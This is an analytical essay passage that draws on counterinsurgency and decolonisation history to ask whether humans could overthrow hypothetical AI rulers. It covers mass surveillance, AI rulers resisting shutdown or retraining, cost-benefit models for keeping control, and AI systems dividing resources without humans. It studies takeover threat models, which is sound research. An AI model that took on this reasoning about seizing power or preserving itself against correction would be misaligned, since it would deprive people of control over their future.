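From 1830 to 1859, the Russian empire fought to conquer the Muslim peoples of the Caucasus mountains. Chechen fighters attacked Russian columns from thick beech forest and disappeared before the Russians could respond. The forest also made it very hard to bring up supplies and heavy guns, and without them the mountain strongholds were nearly impregnable. As Arreguín-Toft describes, the Russians eventually cut down so much of the forest that the fighters had nowhere to hide and the guns could get through. By 1859 the artillery was destroying the strongholds, and the resistance soon collapsed. Chechens have rebelled several times since, but Chechnya is still part of Russia.

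In Algeria, the National Liberation Front (FLN) began its war against France in November 1954. Two years later it was bombing cafés in Algiers. In January 1957 the French government gave a paratroop division police powers in the city. The paratroopers numbered the houses, listed who lived in each one and made one resident of each block responsible for reporting strangers. They arrested thousands of people and tortured many of them, often to get the name of the next person in the network. By October they had destroyed the FLN's organisation in the city.

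France then did much the same in the countryside. It built an electrified fence along the Tunisian border to cut off the FLN's army in Tunisia, moved about two million villagers into guarded settlements, and swept the mountains in offensives in 1959 and 1960. The guerrillas who remained inside Algeria could do little more than survive. Yet in September 1959, while the offensives were going well, President de Gaulle offered Algerians a choice about their future, and in 1962 the country became independent under the FLN.

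Balcells and Kalyvas cite Algeria as the famous case of rebels who lost on the battlefield but won through persistence and support at home and abroad. France had largely solved the problem of telling rebels from civilians, but its brutal methods helped turn opinion against the war. Russia had similar military success but no comparable reason to leave. The FLN's fighting still mattered, because without it France would have had little reason to tire of ruling Algeria. But the revolt worked by making French rule a burden, so it depended on a government in Paris that could decide the burden was too great.

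We don't know how often rebels got what they wanted without defeating the occupier's army, as in Algeria. Lyall and Wilson coded wars by who got what they wanted, so their data don't distinguish these wars from ones in which the rebels captured the capital.

### Could AI rulers identify the rebels?

If Lyall and Wilson are right that armies lost because they had too little contact with the population, AI rulers could avoid the problem. A tank crew is out of touch because it sits behind armour and doesn't speak the language. AI systems that ran a country's phones, payments and clinics would talk to nearly everyone, in their own language, every day. They would be in closer contact with the population than any army that bought its food from villages, and they would also have records of where most people had recently been.

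Past surveillance states had to employ people to watch others. In 1989 the East German secret police had about 91,000 staff and roughly 180,000 informers, or one for every 60 people, and even they could follow only a small fraction of conversations. AI systems can already transcribe, translate and summarise speech in bulk. *AGI and Lock-in* raises the idea of assigning an AI system to every person, which would remove the shortage of watchers.

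More surveillance is useful only if it is accurate, because rebels are rare. Suppose 30,000 people in a territory of two million are rebels, and a surveillance system flags 90% of them, or 27,000. The table shows how the results change as the system wrongly flags fewer of the other people.

| Share of innocent people flagged | Innocent people flagged | Share of all flagged people who are rebels |
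|---|---|---|
| 10% | 197,000 | 12% |
| 1% | 19,700 | 58% |
| 0.1% | 1,970 | 93% |
| 0.01% | 197 | 99% |

A ruler who acted on the first row would punish about seven innocent people for every rebel, and would create more rebels in the way Lyall and Wilson describe. In the third row the ratio is reversed, and staying out of the revolt keeps people safe. An army short of interpreters can't investigate 200,000 suspects one by one, but an AI ruler with plenty of computing power might be able to, so it could start with a poor first guess and still reach the accuracy shown near the bottom of the table.

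An occupier can also identify people without knowing which side they are on. By 2011 the United States and its allies had recorded the fingerprints, irises or faces of about 1.1 million Afghans, according to the New York Times. These records helped soldiers match a man to a bomb he had already made. They were much less useful for predicting whether a farmer with no record would help the Taliban the following year, and people can change sides without any earlier sign in the data.

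The war in Gaza is the most thorough recent test. Israel controls the territory's population registry and much of its communications, and it had watched Gaza closely for years before Hamas's attack of October 2023. Israeli intelligence had obtained a version of the attack plan, but officers judged that Hamas couldn't carry it out. In April 2024, +972 Magazine, citing Israeli intelligence officers, reported that a system called Lavender had scored almost every resident on how likely they were to be a militant. It marked up to 37,000 people as suspected militants, and a check of a sample found that about 10% were marked by mistake. The Israeli military denied using AI to identify militants and said the system was a database for cross-checking intelligence.

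The results were poor by the standard of selective punishment. In August 2025 the Guardian, +972 and Local Call reported on a classified Israeli database that listed about 8,900 named fighters as dead or probably dead as of that May. Gaza's health ministry had counted some 53,000 deaths by then, so named fighters were about 17% of the total. The military disputed these figures, and some of the dead not named in the database must also have been fighters. The low share also reflects the choice to bomb homes with families inside, not just failures to identify fighters. Hamas could still put armed men on the streets when a ceasefire began in October 2025.

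China appears to have stopped a series of deadly attacks in its western region of Xinjiang, where it has reported none since the end of 2016. The authorities responded to the attacks by building a system that combined checkpoints, cameras, phone searches and official records. A leaked bulletin, which the International Consortium of Investigative Journalists published in 2019, shows that the system flagged 24,412 people in southern Xinjiang in one week of June 2017, and that officials sent 15,683 of them to camps. But the state detained perhaps a million people, so it did not suppress the violence by picking out the few who were dangerous. It also never faced an organised insurgency there on the scale of Algeria's.

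Surveillance has not stopped people elsewhere from taking up arms. Rustad (2025), in *Conflict Trends*, counts 61 conflicts involving at least one state in 2024, the most in any year since 1946. Some of those were wars between states, and many of the governments involved had little surveillance. The systems used in Gaza and Xinjiang were also much less capable than the AI of late 2026, so their errors are weak evidence of what AI rulers could do.

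An AI ruler would have a further advantage if it used no human staff. During the Irish War of Independence, from 1919 to 1921, several Dublin detectives assigned to catch the rebels secretly passed them information. Every occupier that relied on local clerks and policemen ran this risk, and so would an AI ruler that still needed human officials.

If AI rulers had good information, guerrillas would therefore lose much of what has kept them alive. Arreguín-Toft lists two requirements for guerrilla war, a place of refuge and a population willing to help, and both work largely by keeping the stronger side ignorant. Without them, few revolts would grow large enough to appear in data like Lyall and Wilson's, which leave out revolts that the incumbent stops at the start. People under AI rule might then never be able to revolt repeatedly, as Algerians did. Revolts that did get going would still do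 damage, but they would end AI rule only if the AI rulers, like France and unlike Russia, could come to prefer leaving.

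## Why did imperial powers stop paying to hold their colonies?

Most colonial powers that left after 1945, including France in Algeria, had enough soldiers and money to stay longer. The usual explanation, that they lost the will to stay, explains little unless we know who lost it and why.

### Limited war and total war

Mack (1975), in *Why Big Nations Lose Small Wars*, argues that a colonial war is limited for the occupier because the rebels can't invade its home country, but total for the rebels because an enemy already occupies their land. The French did not expect Algerian troops to invade France, so the war in Algeria had to compete with schools, pensions and tax cuts for money and attention. Even at the peak of the Vietnam War in 1968, American troops there made up only about 0.25% of the US population.

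Rebels can therefore win without winning battles, as long as they survive and keep inflicting losses. An army that spreads out to hold territory is easy to attack, and one that concentrates leaves the rest of the country unguarded. Sending more troops solves that problem but means higher taxes, longer conscription and more deaths. The quarrel over the war then crowds out the government's other plans. Mack thinks leaders concede because they run out of political choices, and seldom because they have a change of heart.

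Mack had finished the article when officers overthrew Portugal's government in April 1974, and he added a conclusion about Portugal and Northern Ireland. He thought the question for Portugal and Britain was now when and how to withdraw. Portugal left Africa within two years. But the British army's operation in Northern Ireland went on until 2007, and the territory is still part of the United Kingdom. Paramilitaries killed about 700 British soldiers there in 38 years, fewer than 20 a year on average, and most of the population wanted Britain to stay. A limited war can evidently last for decades if losses stay low.

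Merom's *How Democracies Lose Small Wars* (2003) puts more weight on the occupier's political system. It argues that a democracy can't find a level of violence its citizens will accept, because restraint prolongs the war and gets more soldiers killed, while brutality might end it sooner but outrages part of the educated middle class. That minority can change policy if the state depends on society for soldiers and free institutions give critics influence. Merom's main cases are France in Algeria and Israel in Lebanon. In a passage quoted by the journal Azure, Merom writes that less democratic states can expect "fewer and lesser domestic obstacles" when they fight brutally.

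### Earlier publics paid more

Nineteenth-century rebels couldn't invade Europe either, so by Mack's argument the colonial powers should have tired of those wars too. Mack answers that the colonial powers won most of them quickly, before opposition could form at home. France held Indochina for more than sixty years with a locally based army of about 15,000, but couldn't hold it in 1954 with nearly 200,000 troops.

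However, some of the earlier wars were long and deadly. While France was conquering Algeria between 1831 and 1851, about 3,300 of its soldiers died in combat and 92,000 died in hospital, mostly of disease. That is nearly four times as many as it lost in the war that ended its rule there. Britain lost about 22,000 soldiers in the South African War of 1899 to 1902, close to the French toll in Algeria from 1954 to 1962, and from a population of similar size. Mack counts the South African War as one of the few early colonial wars that divided the public at home. Yet the government fighting it won a general election in 1900 and later won the war.

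One change was in who did the fighting. In the 1840s France chose conscripts by lottery, a family with money could pay for a substitute, and fewer than 1% of the population could vote. Britain sent regular soldiers and volunteers to South Africa. In 1956 France sent conscripts of every class to Algeria, and their parents could vote. MacDonald finds that foreign rulers lost far more often in the twentieth century, and attributes this to changes in how profitable and how legitimate colonial rule was. If that is right, weak will was partly a result of these changes, so we can't treat it as a separate cause.

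### Three withdrawals

| | France in Algeria | Portugal in Africa | Britain's colonies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fighting | 1954–1962 | 1961–1974 | 1945–1967, in several colonies |
| Peak troops | About 400,000 | About 150,000, many of them African | About 100,000 in Palestine in 1947 |
| Deaths among the ruler's forces | About 25,000 | 8,000 to 9,000 | Roughly 3,000 British |
| Cost | About a fifth of the state budget in 1959, including development spending | About 40% of the state budget at its height | About £55 million in Kenya, or 0.3% of one year's national income |
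| Who gave up | Voters and conscripts | Career officers | Ministers and the Treasury |
| How they changed policy | Referendums, and refusal to join a coup | A coup | Cabinet decisions |

**France.** When the Algerian revolt began in 1954, the interior minister, François Mitterrand, declared that the only negotiation was war. More than a million conscripts served in Algeria, many for over two years. Mack thinks that most French people had little sympathy for the rebels and turned against the war because of the burden it placed on France. Torture by the army also created opposition, as Merom's theory predicts, but the majority who favored leaving extended far beyond intellectuals. In January 1961, about 75% of voters approved self-determination for Algeria.

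Three months later, four retired generals seized Algiers to keep it French. President de Gaulle appealed to the troops by radio, many conscripts refused to follow the plotters, and the coup collapsed within five days. In April 1962 about 91% of voters in France approved the peace agreement. Algeria's million settlers couldn't hold the country without the French army. Mack notes that the army's last task was to hunt down the settlers' terrorist organisation.

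Portugal was a dictatorship, so voters could not end its wars in Angola, Guinea and Mozambique. Young men could only emigrate, and thousands did. The career officers had the means and the motive to end the wars. They went back to Africa for tour after tour, and they feared the government would blame them for a defeat. It had already dismissed the commander who surrendered Goa to India in 1961. In 1972 General António de Spínola, the governor of Guinea, wanted to negotiate with the rebels there, but the prime minister, Marcelo Caetano, told him he would prefer an honourable military defeat.

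In July 1973 a Portuguese decree let conscript officers gain seniority over career officers after a short course. Captains began meeting to protest about promotion, and by the next spring they were planning to overthrow the government. They overthrew it in less than a day on 25 April 1974. The colonial wars had given a grievance to a few hundred officers who also commanded the troops in Lisbon.

The coup limits how far we can take Merom's argument, because a ruling elite can divide over a war even if the public has no say. Censorship and the lack of free elections helped Portugal fight for thirteen years, longer than France managed in Algeria, but they also left it with no peaceful way to change policy. Mack had noticed before the coup that younger technocrats wanted to join the European market and knew that the wars were an obstacle.

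**Britain.** The number of people under British rule outside the United Kingdom fell from about 700 million in 1945 to about 5 million in 1965. Britain fought in several colonies, but it lost few soldiers and withdrew mostly without war. Ministers chose to withdraw when they were short of money and had other uses for it. In 1946 Britain had to borrow $3.75 billion from the United States, and it owed India more than £1 billion for wartime supplies. It left India in 1947 and Palestine in 1948.

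Most of the African colonies became independent after 1957, when Britain was richer. In January 1957 the new prime minister, Harold Macmillan, asked officials for something like a profit and loss account for each colony. They reported that the economic arguments for keeping the colonies and for leaving were fairly evenly balanced. The same government decided to end conscription, which would leave fewer troops for colonial emergencies. After a currency crisis in 1967, ministers decided to withdraw from the Persian Gulf as well. The ruler of Abu Dhabi offered to pay for the British troops there, but Britain refused, so their cost can't have been the only reason for leaving.

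*Letting Go Without a Fight* (Goldsmith and He, 2008), a study of decolonisation from 1900 to 1994, found that democratic empires were significantly less likely than others to go to war with colonies that were becoming independent. The effect seemed to come mainly from institutional limits on the executive, and less from mass politics or political competition. This fits Britain, where the cabinet could give up a colony that most voters never thought about.

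### Exhaustion or calculation?

The economic explanation is that holding colonies stopped being profitable. A mine or a plantation is easy to seize and tax. As economies develop, more of their income comes from skills, trade and complex industry. Occupation can easily ruin these, and foreign powers can often profit from them without ruling. Soldiers' wages also rise with wages at home. Suppose a colony yields £15 million a year and its garrison's wages cost £10 million. If wages triple and the yield stays the same, a £5 million profit becomes a £15 million loss, even if nobody rebels. Merom describes a related theory by the political scientist Robert Gilpin, in which great powers expand until their empires cost more than they bring in, and then decline.

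Leaving was also cheaper if the economic benefits could continue. Mack points out that Britain and France gave up the cost of administering their African colonies but kept their investments and trading links. Portugal was too poor to compete on those terms, and it expected to lose Angola's oil and minerals along with political control. European governments had hoped to hand power to friendly local leaders over several decades, but Jansen and Osterhammel explain that events rarely followed that plan.

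Exhaustion and calculation both predict withdrawal, and several kinds of evidence could separate them.

- **The ruler's finances.** An exhausted power should leave when it is short of money. That describes Britain in 1947, but the French economy grew by about 5% a year during the Algerian war, and Portugal's grew even faster in the decade before the coup.
- **Quiet colonies.** A power that calculates should give up colonies that aren't fighting, as Britain and France did across most of Africa. This evidence is weaker than it looks, because they may have left to avoid another Algeria.
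- **Valuable colonies.** On a simple calculation, rulers should hold on longest where there is most to gain. But France left Algeria six years after finding a large oil field in the Sahara, though it did negotiate to keep its companies' rights there.
- **Private records.** Ministers' own papers may show what they expected to gain or lose. Macmillan's review suggests that money alone didn't decide the matter, and the cabinet also worried about unrest, its allies and Britain's reputation.

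Goldsmith and He report that declining empires were less likely to fight departing colonies, which both explanations would predict. Britain's later withdrawals look mostly like calculation. France made a similar calculation, but only because the war forced it to. Portugal could have kept paying, but its officers were exhausted. In all three cases, the people who decided to leave could expect to live safely and well afterward.

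We should be careful about treating such peaceful withdrawals as normal. Szostak writes in *Unprecedented Development* that they were almost unheard of in earlier history, because empires usually declined through invasion or internal rebellion.

### Succession and lost conviction

A ruler who has spent years defending a policy may find it harder to drop than a successor would. The Soviet Union, one of Caplan's examples, fits this pattern. Soviet leaders sent tanks into Hungary in 1956 and Czechoslovakia in 1968. Three elderly leaders died between November 1982 and March 1985, and their successor, Mikhail Gorbachev, who took over at 54, let Eastern Europe go in 1989. The Soviet economy was also in trouble by then, so the change of leader was not the only cause.

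*AGI and Lock-in* cites Sandberg's estimate that dictators would stay in power only four years longer without ageing. This is compatible with Caplan's emphasis on succession. If a dictator has a 7% chance each year of losing power through a coup, a revolt or some other political event, and a 3% chance of dying or becoming too ill to rule, his average time in power is about 1/0.10, or 10 years. Without ageing, it would be about 1/0.07, or 14 years. Ageing makes little difference on average because most dictators lose power for political reasons before they die or become too ill to rule, but it matters much more for one who has already eliminated his rivals, as Stalin had.

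The colonial cases suggest that a new leader is neither necessary nor sufficient for giving up a colony. When António Salazar, who had ruled Portugal since 1932, had a stroke in 1968, Caetano replaced him and continued the wars for almost six years. De Gaulle returned to power in 1958 with the support of people who expected him to keep Algeria, but then changed the policy himself. Turnover seems to have mattered more in the lower ranks. The Portuguese captains were mostly in their thirties and could expect many more years of the same war.

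AI rulers would not die of old age, but they might still have successors. Developers now replace their leading models within months. AI rulers that wanted to become more capable might likewise have to train new systems, whose goals could differ from their own. Turnover could then be much faster than in any human government. But AI rulers would have strong reasons to test each successor first, and unlike Salazar, they could keep the old version running to check the new one.

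### Would AI rulers want to leave?

Mack's theory gives little reason to expect AI rulers to give up power, because it depends on the stronger side being safe at home. AI systems whose data centres and power stations stood among the people they ruled would have no separate home country. If people regained power, they might shut the systems down or retrain them to pursue different goals, so the war would be total for both sides. Mack thinks this is why settlers fight on after the home country gives up. White Rhodesians, about 5% of their country's population, declared independence from Britain in 1965 to avoid majority rule and held out for fourteen years.

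Casualties would also matter less. Losing a robot or server would cost only money if its software were copied elsewhere, and no family would be bereaved. AI rulers with no human soldiers would not depend on society in the way Merom's theory requires, and they might have no public to persuade. Disagreement among the AI systems is a more plausible constraint. If several systems with different goals had to approve a war, some might refuse to keep funding it, as a cabinet can, which would fit Goldsmith and He's finding about limits on the executive. A single system running many loyal copies would not face this constraint.

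The rulers might still have better uses for their resources. In 2022, computing power similar to a human brain's cost $10 an hour. At that price, assigning a full-time AI watcher to each of eight billion people would have cost about $700 trillion a year, more than six times the world's output. If the price fell a thousandfold, the cost would be about $700 billion a year, less than 1% of output and a much lighter burden than Algeria was for France. *AGI and Lock-in* also suggests that a dominant institution might need only enough surveillance to stop people from building weapons of mass destruction, creating a rival power or settling other parts of space. If control is this cheap, the rulers might never face the pressure that drove France and Portugal out.

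The best argument that AI rulers would give up governing people is that they might not care about it. Portugal's leaders believed in a national mission in Africa, but an AI system that wanted only to run its factories or prove theorems would take no pride in governing Nigeria. It might prefer to hand over courts, schools and cities as soon as they became a nuisance.

However, indifferent rulers lose little by making concessions only if free people would be harmless. Suppose rulers gain *B* a year from controlling people and spend *C* a year to do it. If they gave up control, there would be a chance *r* each year that people would turn on them, and they would lose *L* if that happened. They do better to stay as long as *B* + *rL* is greater than *C*. For Britain in Nigeria, *rL* was close to zero, so a small expense was enough to justify leaving. Suppose instead that an AI ruler gains nothing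 from controlling people (*B* = 0) and spends 5 units a year on it. If it would lose 1,000 units in a human attack, and giving up control would create a 2% chance of one each year, then *rL* is 20. That is more than the 5 units it spends, so it does better to stay.

This is a particular problem for near-peer rulers, because people can still hurt them. Goldsmith and He similarly found that, in empires, war was more likely when the colony was close in power to the home country. AI rulers that were far stronger could safely be generous, but they could also take back whatever they had given.

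A deal might still be possible if people could credibly promise not to shut the AI systems down, or if a long struggle would put the rulers at risk. In the meantime, the least demanding arrangement for an indifferent ruler might resemble British protection of the Gulf states, where local rulers ran most internal affairs and Britain controlled foreign relations. People could live much as they liked, but they would not have regained the power to decide their society's future. AI systems don't need air or food, so they might eventually be able to move most of their machines into space. Even then, they would leave people fully in charge of Earth only if they were confident that nobody would follow them or build a competitor.

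## How did rival powers help end empires?

A ruler who wants to stay can still lose power to someone stronger. Few conquered peoples could expel their rulers alone, but most empires had enemies, and sometimes even an empire's allies wanted it to withdraw. A war between great powers could break a ruler's control of a colony. A patron, meaning an outside state that backs a resistance movement, could send arms or offer refuge. A stronger state could also press the ruler to leave.

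### War between great powers: Indonesia, 1942 to 1945

Before the Second World War, Indonesian nationalists were far from taking power. The Dutch had put down communist revolts in 1926 and 1927, and in the 1930s they sent the main nationalist leaders, including Sukarno and Mohammad Hatta, into internal exile.

Japanese troops landed on Java on 1 March 1942, and the Dutch forces surrendered about a week later. Japan wanted Indonesia's oil, and it ruled more harshly than the Dutch had. Famine and forced labour killed an estimated two to four million people. But Japan was short of soldiers, so it trained Indonesians to help defend the islands. Quillette's *An Ambivalent Relationship* (2026) reports that nearly two million young Indonesians belonged to a militia by early 1945. Most had little equipment, but one force, PETA, had Indonesian commanders and 20,000 rifles. Its members included Sudirman,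 who later commanded the republic's army.

Sukarno declared Indonesia's independence on 17 August 1945, two days after Japan announced its surrender. The first British troops arrived about six weeks later, and the Netherlands, which Germany had occupied until that May, could not send a large army until 1946. In the meantime the republic set up a government, recruited many of the men Japan had trained and took over Japanese weapons.

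Without the war, Indonesia might still have become independent in the 1950s or 1960s, when most other colonies did. But it is hard to see how the nationalists could have formed an army while the Dutch were in control. Japan removed the Dutch from power, and the Allies then defeated Japan before the Dutch were ready to return. If Japan had won, it would have replaced the Dutch as Indonesia's ruler.

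Napoleon's invasion of Spain in 1808 created a similar opening in Spanish America. With the king a prisoner, local councils took power in several capitals in 1810. But the king returned in 1814 and sent about 10,000 troops the next year, and by the end of 1816 Spain had recovered most of what it had lost. The rebels won partly because another Spanish army, waiting at Cádiz to sail against them, mutinied in 1820. A war between rulers gives their subjects some time to act, but they may lose their gains if their ruler recovers before they have secured them.

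### A patron: China and Vietnam, 1950 to 1954

The Viet Minh, the communist-led movement for Vietnamese independence, went to war with France in December 1946. For three years it survived in the countryside, mostly with captured or homemade weapons, but it could not take strong French posts.

Late in 1949 the Chinese communists won their civil war and reached the Vietnamese border. China sent advisers and weapons and trained whole Viet Minh units on its own territory, where France could not attack them without risking war with China. In the autumn of 1950 the Viet Minh drove the French from their border posts, killing or capturing about 5,000 men. Supplies could then cross the border much more freely.

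In November 1953 France placed a garrison at Dien Bien Phu, a remote valley that it could supply only by air. The Viet Minh dragged heavy guns supplied by China into the surrounding hills, where French officers had thought artillery could not survive. Anti-aircraft guns sent by the Soviet Union through China helped close the airstrip. The garrison fell on 7 May 1954 after an eight-week siege, and that July France agreed to leave northern Vietnam.

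Without China's help, the Viet Minh would probably have survived, but it could not have won a battle like Dien Bien Phu. It might still have outlasted the French, as the Algerians did. But France had help too, with the United States paying most of the cost of its war by 1954.

Malaya gives some idea of how rebels fare without a patron. Communist guerrillas there had no friendly state across the border, and Britain defeated them in a war that lasted from 1948 to 1960. As in Kenya, defeating the rebels did not save British rule. Malaya became independent in 1957, during the war, under a government friendly to Britain. Britain's military victory was unusual. *Why Foreign Counterinsurgency Campaigns Fail* (Butler 2009) counts 17 campaigns by foreign powers against insurgents between 1945 and 1997, and the foreign powers won only five. Butler attributes the failures largely to great-power support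 for the rebels and opposition in the United Nations, and finds that the choice of counterinsurgency strategy made little difference. Seventeen wars are too few to separate these causes, and patrons may prefer to back movements that already look likely to win.

Patrons also have aims of their own. At the 1954 Geneva peace conference, China and the Soviet Union pressed the Viet Minh to accept the division of Vietnam at the 17th parallel, well north of the line it had asked for. China feared that the Americans would intervene if the war continued. Vietnam was not reunited until 1975, after a much longer war. In Tibet, another of Butler's cases, the CIA trained and supplied guerrillas against China from 1957. It wound down the programme around 1969, about when the United States began to seek better relations with China, and Tibet is still under Chinese rule.

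### Pressure from a stronger state: Suez, 1956

Egypt had been formally independent since 1922, but British troops left the Suez Canal only in June 1956. On 26 July President Gamal Abdel Nasser nationalised the company that ran the canal. Britain and France, which together owned most of the company's shares, secretly agreed with Israel to take the canal back. Israel invaded Egypt on 29 October, and Britain and France began bombing two days later. By 6 November their troops had captured Port Said, at the canal's northern end.

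*Was Suez in 1956 the First Financial Crisis of the Twenty-First Century?* (Boughton 2001) explains that the pound was Britain's weak point. Britain had fixed the pound's value at $2.80. When people sold pounds, the Bank of England had to buy them with dollars from its reserves, and the Bank assumed that if reserves fell below $2 billion, markets would expect a devaluation. Britain was earning more abroad than it spent, so its economy was reasonably sound. But once the fighting started, speculators sold pounds so fast that the reserves were soon close to that limit.

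Harold Macmillan, then Britain's chancellor, had expected American help, but the United States opposed the invasion of Egypt and withheld its help. On 6 November 1956 the cabinet agreed to a ceasefire. Macmillan thought this would be enough to secure American help, but the US government wanted every soldier withdrawn. George Humphrey, the US treasury secretary, replied that the United States would help when Britain was "conforming to rather than defying the United Nations".

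On 3 December, the day before Macmillan had to announce that Britain's reserves had fallen below $2 billion, the British government promised to withdraw. Humphrey then proposed that the International Monetary Fund (IMF) lend Britain $561 million at once and hold another $739 million ready. The fund's rules prohibited loans to cover a large and sustained outflow of capital, which was essentially Britain's problem, but the board approved the package with only Egypt abstaining. British and French troops had left by 22 December, and the last Israeli troops left the following March.

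Breuss-Burgess notes in *The Eyes of the World Are Upon You* that historians used to attribute the withdrawal to American pressure, whereas more recent work gives international organisations a larger part. According to Boughton, however, the IMF's board was ratifying a deal that Britain and the United States had already made.

Egypt's army could not have stopped the invasion, so without American pressure Egypt would probably have lost control of the canal for a time. Egypt might have recovered it later, since Britain had kept about 80,000 troops in the canal zone in the early 1950s and still agreed to leave, partly because of guerrilla attacks. American pressure therefore spared Egypt an occupation, and perhaps a long guerrilla war, but it may not have changed who eventually controlled the canal.

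On 4 November 1956, two days before the Suez ceasefire, Soviet tanks entered Budapest to crush the Hungarian revolution. The United States condemned this too. Its pressure had worked on Britain because Britain depended on it, but the Soviet Union needed nothing that the United States could easily withhold, and the United States would not risk a nuclear war. Hungary remained under Soviet control for another 33 years.

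### The Dutch in 1949

The Dutch also depended on the United States when they fought to recover Indonesia, but they held out longer than Britain did at Suez. At first Washington largely supported them. Its view changed in 1948, partly because the Indonesian republic had crushed a communist uprising and now looked like a useful barrier to communism. In December the Dutch attacked anyway and captured Sukarno and Hatta. Within days the United States stopped Marshall Plan aid to the colony, which had been allotted about $62 million, but the Netherlands could keep drawing its own aid, according to NZPA's *Marshall Aid Halted*.

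The threat became more serious the following spring. The State Department's *Memorandum of Conversation* (1949) records that on 31 March Dean Acheson, the secretary of state, told the Dutch foreign minister, Dirk Stikker, that without a settlement in Indonesia there was no chance Congress would pay for military supplies to the Netherlands. Acheson also warned that Congress might cut the country's economic aid. When the Dutch ambassador asked for conditions that applied to every country, Acheson answered that the issue was a matter of "hard political facts", not principle. The Dutch gave up Indonesia that December.

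Van der Eng (1988), in *Marshall Aid as a Catalyst in the Decolonization of Indonesia, 1947–49*, argues that the Americans did not force the Dutch out of Indonesia, because neither the offer of aid in 1947 nor the apparent threat to it in December 1948 stopped the Dutch from launching offensives. According to the Dutch Australian Cultural Centre's summary of the article, aid was one pressure among several, and the Dutch came to think that a settlement would protect their businesses better than continued rule. The events of 1948 support van der Eng's argument, but those of 1949 are less decisive, because the threat to aid was larger then and the Dutch did negotiate. Indonesian guerrillas also contributed by fighting on after their leaders were captured. If they had stopped, Washington would have had much less reason to think that Dutch rule was creating disorder.

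### New masters, and rulers who helped each other

European powers fought each other for most of the period from 1500 to 1815, but outside the Americas their wars seldom freed the people they ruled. In seven of the eighteen conquests in the sample, control passed from one state to another. The Dutch, for example, took many of Portugal's ports in the seventeenth century. Portuguese colonies became the main target of Dutch expansion because Portugal shared a king with Spain from 1580 to 1640 and the Dutch were fighting Spain for independence, according to Lumen Learning's *European Exploration of Africa*.

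Local rulers who joined the Dutch took a large risk. When a Dutch fleet captured Luanda, in Angola, in 1641, the king of Kongo and Queen Njinga of Ndongo and Matamba allied with the Dutch against the Portuguese. Seven years later a fleet from Brazil retook the city and the Dutch left. Njinga had to retreat inland, and Kongo had to negotiate with Portugal. A lasting Dutch victory might not have ended foreign exploitation, because the Dutch had come largely to take over the slave trade.

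The United States acted differently in 1949 and 1956 because it could get most of what it wanted without governing the countries involved. It wanted a stable, anti-communist Indonesia, and it wanted to keep Arab countries from turning to the Soviet Union. A rival power is more useful to a ruled people when it gains more from their independence than from taking their territory, since a rival that wants the territory may simply become the new ruler.

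Rival powers also cooperated to keep their subjects weak. In Brussels in 1890, they agreed to restrict modern guns in Africa, and they justified this as a way to stop the slave trade and wars among Africans. The treaty, as printed by The London Gazette in 1892, covered the area between 20 degrees north and 22 degrees south, from the Atlantic to the Indian Ocean. Imported guns had to go into public warehouses. Officials could release long-outdated flintlocks, but they could release rifles and breech-loaders only to some licence holders and the colonial governments' own forces.

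Other articles of the treaty required the powers to share information about the arms trade, punish smugglers and stop guns from crossing their borders (Qatar Digital Library, *Brussels Conference and general rules and procedure on slave traffic*). According to *Zoning Control* (2022), colonial governments needed the treaty as a counterpart to the Berlin Act of 1885, which had set rules for claiming territory on the African coast.

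The ban failed where the powers' interests diverged. Ethiopia was inside the zone, but France and Russia wanted to check Italy's expansion there, and Emperor Menelik II kept acquiring rifles. Italy had supplied some of them when it hoped to make him a client. In 1896 Menelik's army of roughly 100,000 men destroyed an Italian force at Adwa, and Ethiopia stayed independent for another forty years.

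### Who could help people under AI rule?

*AGI and Lock-in* identifies alien civilisations as the main outsiders that could still threaten a single AI government of the whole world. Such a government could form without conquest if most of the world's economic and military powers agreed to set it up. People could get outside help only if power were divided. There might be several AI rulers with different aims, some countries might still govern themselves, or some AI systems might remain loyal to people.

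AI development is divided as of late 2026. The most capable public models come from three American companies, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. The best models with open weights (the numbers that make up a trained model, which anyone can download) come from China and are some months behind. The leading companies also have stronger unreleased models, so outsiders can't measure the gap exactly.

A lead of a few months matters more the faster AI is improving. Suppose one developer is six months ahead and the ability of AI, on some measure, doubles every six months. The leader's systems are then twice as capable as its followers'. If AI took over the research and cut the doubling time to one month, the same lead would make them 64 times as capable. The followers might then be little use as patrons, even though they were still only six months behind.

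The number of companies is also a poor measure of whether the AI systems that hold power have incompatible goals, which is what matters for people. Three companies in one country answer to one government, which could merge their projects or take control of them. Systems from different developers might have similar goals because they learned from similar data, and copies of one model might disagree if they were later trained differently.

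### Would AI systems bargain over people's heads?

Rivals often do better by dividing the resources they want than by fighting over them. Suppose AI system A has a 60% chance of winning a war against system B, and the war would destroy a fifth of the resources. By fighting, A can expect 0.6 × 0.8, or 48% of the original resources, and B can expect 32%. Any division that gives A more than 48% and B more than 32% is better for both than war, and they could agree on one without leaving anything for people.

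Human governments sometimes miss such deals because they misjudge each other's strength or don't trust each other's promises. AI rulers might find them easier to make. Forethought suggests that two countries could make a treaty binding by building all their military and police AI to obey it, and letting each side verify that the other had done so. This would require a much better understanding of how AI systems work inside than anyone has now. If it worked, AI rulers could enforce a ban on helping each other's subjects far more strictly than the signatories at Brussels could. It would also make wars between AI rulers rarer, so their subjects would get fewer chances like the one a war gave the Indonesians.

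AI rulers might not even need a treaty. Forethought points out that if defence became much easier than attack, a balance of power could last indefinitely, with no ruler able to interfere in another's territory. Each ruler's subjects would then be as isolated from outside help as they would be under a single world government.

Even a war between AI rulers might not help humans end AI rule. Japan armed Indonesians because it was short of men, but an AI ruler could run more copies of itself instead, as long as it had the hardware. The war could also cause people terrible suffering, as the Japanese occupation did, and the winner might be stronger than either side had been before.

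### Would rivalry give people allies?

The case for optimism is that a weak party can be a valuable ally when stronger ones are evenly matched. Suppose that whoever commands more than half the available power wins, and that system A has 45%, system B has 40% and people have 15%. No one can win alone, but any two can beat the third, so people's support is as useful to A as B's. If A's share rises to 51%, people's support no longer affects who wins. This is a very crude model of power, but it shows why people with a small share of power could have a lot of influence and then suddenly lose it.

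A and B could still join forces against people, so much depends on which partner each prefers. They might choose each other because they could verify each other's promises, while human governments change their policies and leaders. But A might prefer people because they would demand less than B and be less dangerous after the war. The Tlaxcalans found Cortés a convenient ally for much the same reason, although they badly misjudged what would follow him.

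Rivalry can help a weak country even without a war, as it helped Egypt in the 1950s. Nasser bought Soviet-bloc arms in 1955, and the Americans' fear of losing more of the Middle East was one reason they opposed their allies a year later. People whose land, factories or power stations mattered to several AI rulers might be able to bargain in the same way. Rivals would also have a reason to expose each other's secret plans. If one AI learned that another was preparing to seize a country's power grid, it might warn the people there, whether or not it cared about them.

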